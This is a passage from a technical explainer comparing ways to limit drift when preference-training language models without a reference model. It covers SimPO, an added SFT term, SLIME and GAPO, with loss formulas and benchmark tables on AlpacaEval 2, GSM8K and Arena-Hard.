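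These findings don't carry over directly to SimPO on a fixed dataset, where the policy can't produce new responses that exploit a reward model's errors. They probably matter more for developers who run SimPO in repeated rounds on newly generated responses. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed data and SimPO's target margin partly replace the reference. When they trained Pythia 1B with DPO, the average reference gap in each batch stayed within a narrow range, so a constant could approximate it, although batch averages hide how much the gap varies between pairs. They conclude that a reference is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent over-optimisation on fixed data.

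### What can replace the reference?

An SFT term, which subtracts the chosen response's mean log-probability from the loss, addresses displacement directly. The two possible training outcomes in the table at the start of this section have the same SimPO loss, but the SFT term adds 1.0 to the first and 3.0 to the second, so the first would now have the lower loss. When Meng and colleagues added an SFT term to SimPO for Llama-3-8B Instruct with the better labels, the model's GSM8K score was 64.1% instead of 55.7%, closer to the 68.7% it had before preference training. But the same term lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points.

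Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine a weak SFT term with a limit on how improbable the rejected response's tokens can become. With a_w as the chosen response's mean log-probability, g as the per-token gap and p as the probability of a rejected token, their loss is

loss = −0.1 · a_w + 0.1 · mean[ softplus(−log p − 1.25)^2.5 ] + max(0, 1.5 − g) · σ(−2.5 · (g − 1))

Softplus, log(1 + e^z), is a smooth version of max(0, z). If the tokens of the rejected response in the example pair all have the same probability, the three terms are 0.20, 0.05 and 2.06, so the preference term dominates. If each rejected token's log-probability fell to −5, the middle term would grow to about 2.8 and counteract any further fall. Once the gap reaches 1.5, the preference term is zero, and the other two terms push up the probabilities of both responses.

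Afanasyev and Iov trained three small models on UltraFeedback. These are their Arena-Hard scores, in per cent:

| Model | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME does about as well as DPO here, given margins of error of one to two points. Afanasyev and Iov attribute SimPO's collapse on Gemma to the chosen responses becoming less likely, but they don't report those probabilities, and they used one fixed setting for each baseline. For SimPO they list γ = 0.2 but no β. If β was 0.1, as it was for DPO, the required per-token gap would be 2.0, far above SimPO's usual range.

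Removing the SFT term from SLIME lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, the largest drop from removing any one part. Its Arena-Hard score fell from 13.1% to 11.1%, which is close to the margin of error. SLIME adds seven settings, and its tests cover chat but not mathematics or safety.

Geometric anchoring uses a different kind of anchor. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, call their method GAPO. For each batch, it finds the small change to the policy's parameters that would most reduce the average per-token gap, and uses the changed model as the anchor. With Γ as the amount by which a particular pair's gap falls under that change, the loss is

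loss = −log σ(βΓ − γ)

The trainer treats the anchor's part of Γ as a constant when it computes the gradient. At β = 2 and γ = 1, a pair has a weight of 0.73 if its gap stays the same and 0.27 if its gap falls by 1. GAPO thus gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is fragile, and these pairs may be mislabelled. With 20% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 27.8% with GAPO and 25.1% with SimPO.

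GAPO also did better than SimPO on mathematics:

| Method | Mistral-7B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B Instruct, GSM8K | Llama-3-8B Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B Base, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8 | 41.8 | 18.2 | 55.5 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 53.0 |
| GAPO | 35.7 | 40.3 | 25.0 | 56.0 |

GAPO closed most or all of the gap between SimPO and DPO on GSM8K, though differences of three or four points on this test are not far beyond chance. The DPO and SimPO win rates match Meng and colleagues' published figures. In a separate test with three more seeds on Mistral, GAPO averaged 34.5% and SimPO 31.4%, so GAPO's lead on chat isn't due to one lucky run.

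The anchor in GAPO moves with the policy, so it doesn't measure distance from the starting model. A pair's weight depends on how sensitive its gap is to the change in parameters, and doesn't necessarily fall as the gap grows. The method therefore offers more protection against unreliable pairs than against drift. It also needs an extra backward pass to find the anchor and an extra forward pass through it, for a total of about six units of compute per pair, compared with four for DPO.

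### Where drift stayed small

Preference training does not always cause forgetting, and it may cause less than other kinds of fine-tuning. In *CapTrack* (2026), DPO caused substantially less loss of existing abilities than fine-tuning on example responses under matched training conditions. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) used preference pairs to update a model's factual knowledge, and several variants of preference training changed the average score on six general benchmarks by no more than the measurement error. Half of the training data in that study was general preference pairs, which probably helped.

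SimPO can also preserve a model's abilities without a reference. Meng and colleagues used it to train Gemma-2-9B at three learning rates between 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. The model's GSM8K score stayed between 87.4% and 88.3%, compared with 87.4% before training and 88.5% after DPO. Its MMLU score fell by at most 1.2 points.

Llama-3-8B Instruct was much more sensitive to the learning rate. These are its scores after SimPO training on the better labels, in per cent. The GSM8K scores come from a different test procedure than the earlier ones:

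| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the model achieved two-thirds of the largest chat gain and lost only 1.5 points on mathematics. Doubling the learning rate lowered its GSM8K score by another 20 points. A developer who compared the three trained models only on AlpacaEval 2 would have chosen the one whose mathematics score had fallen the most.
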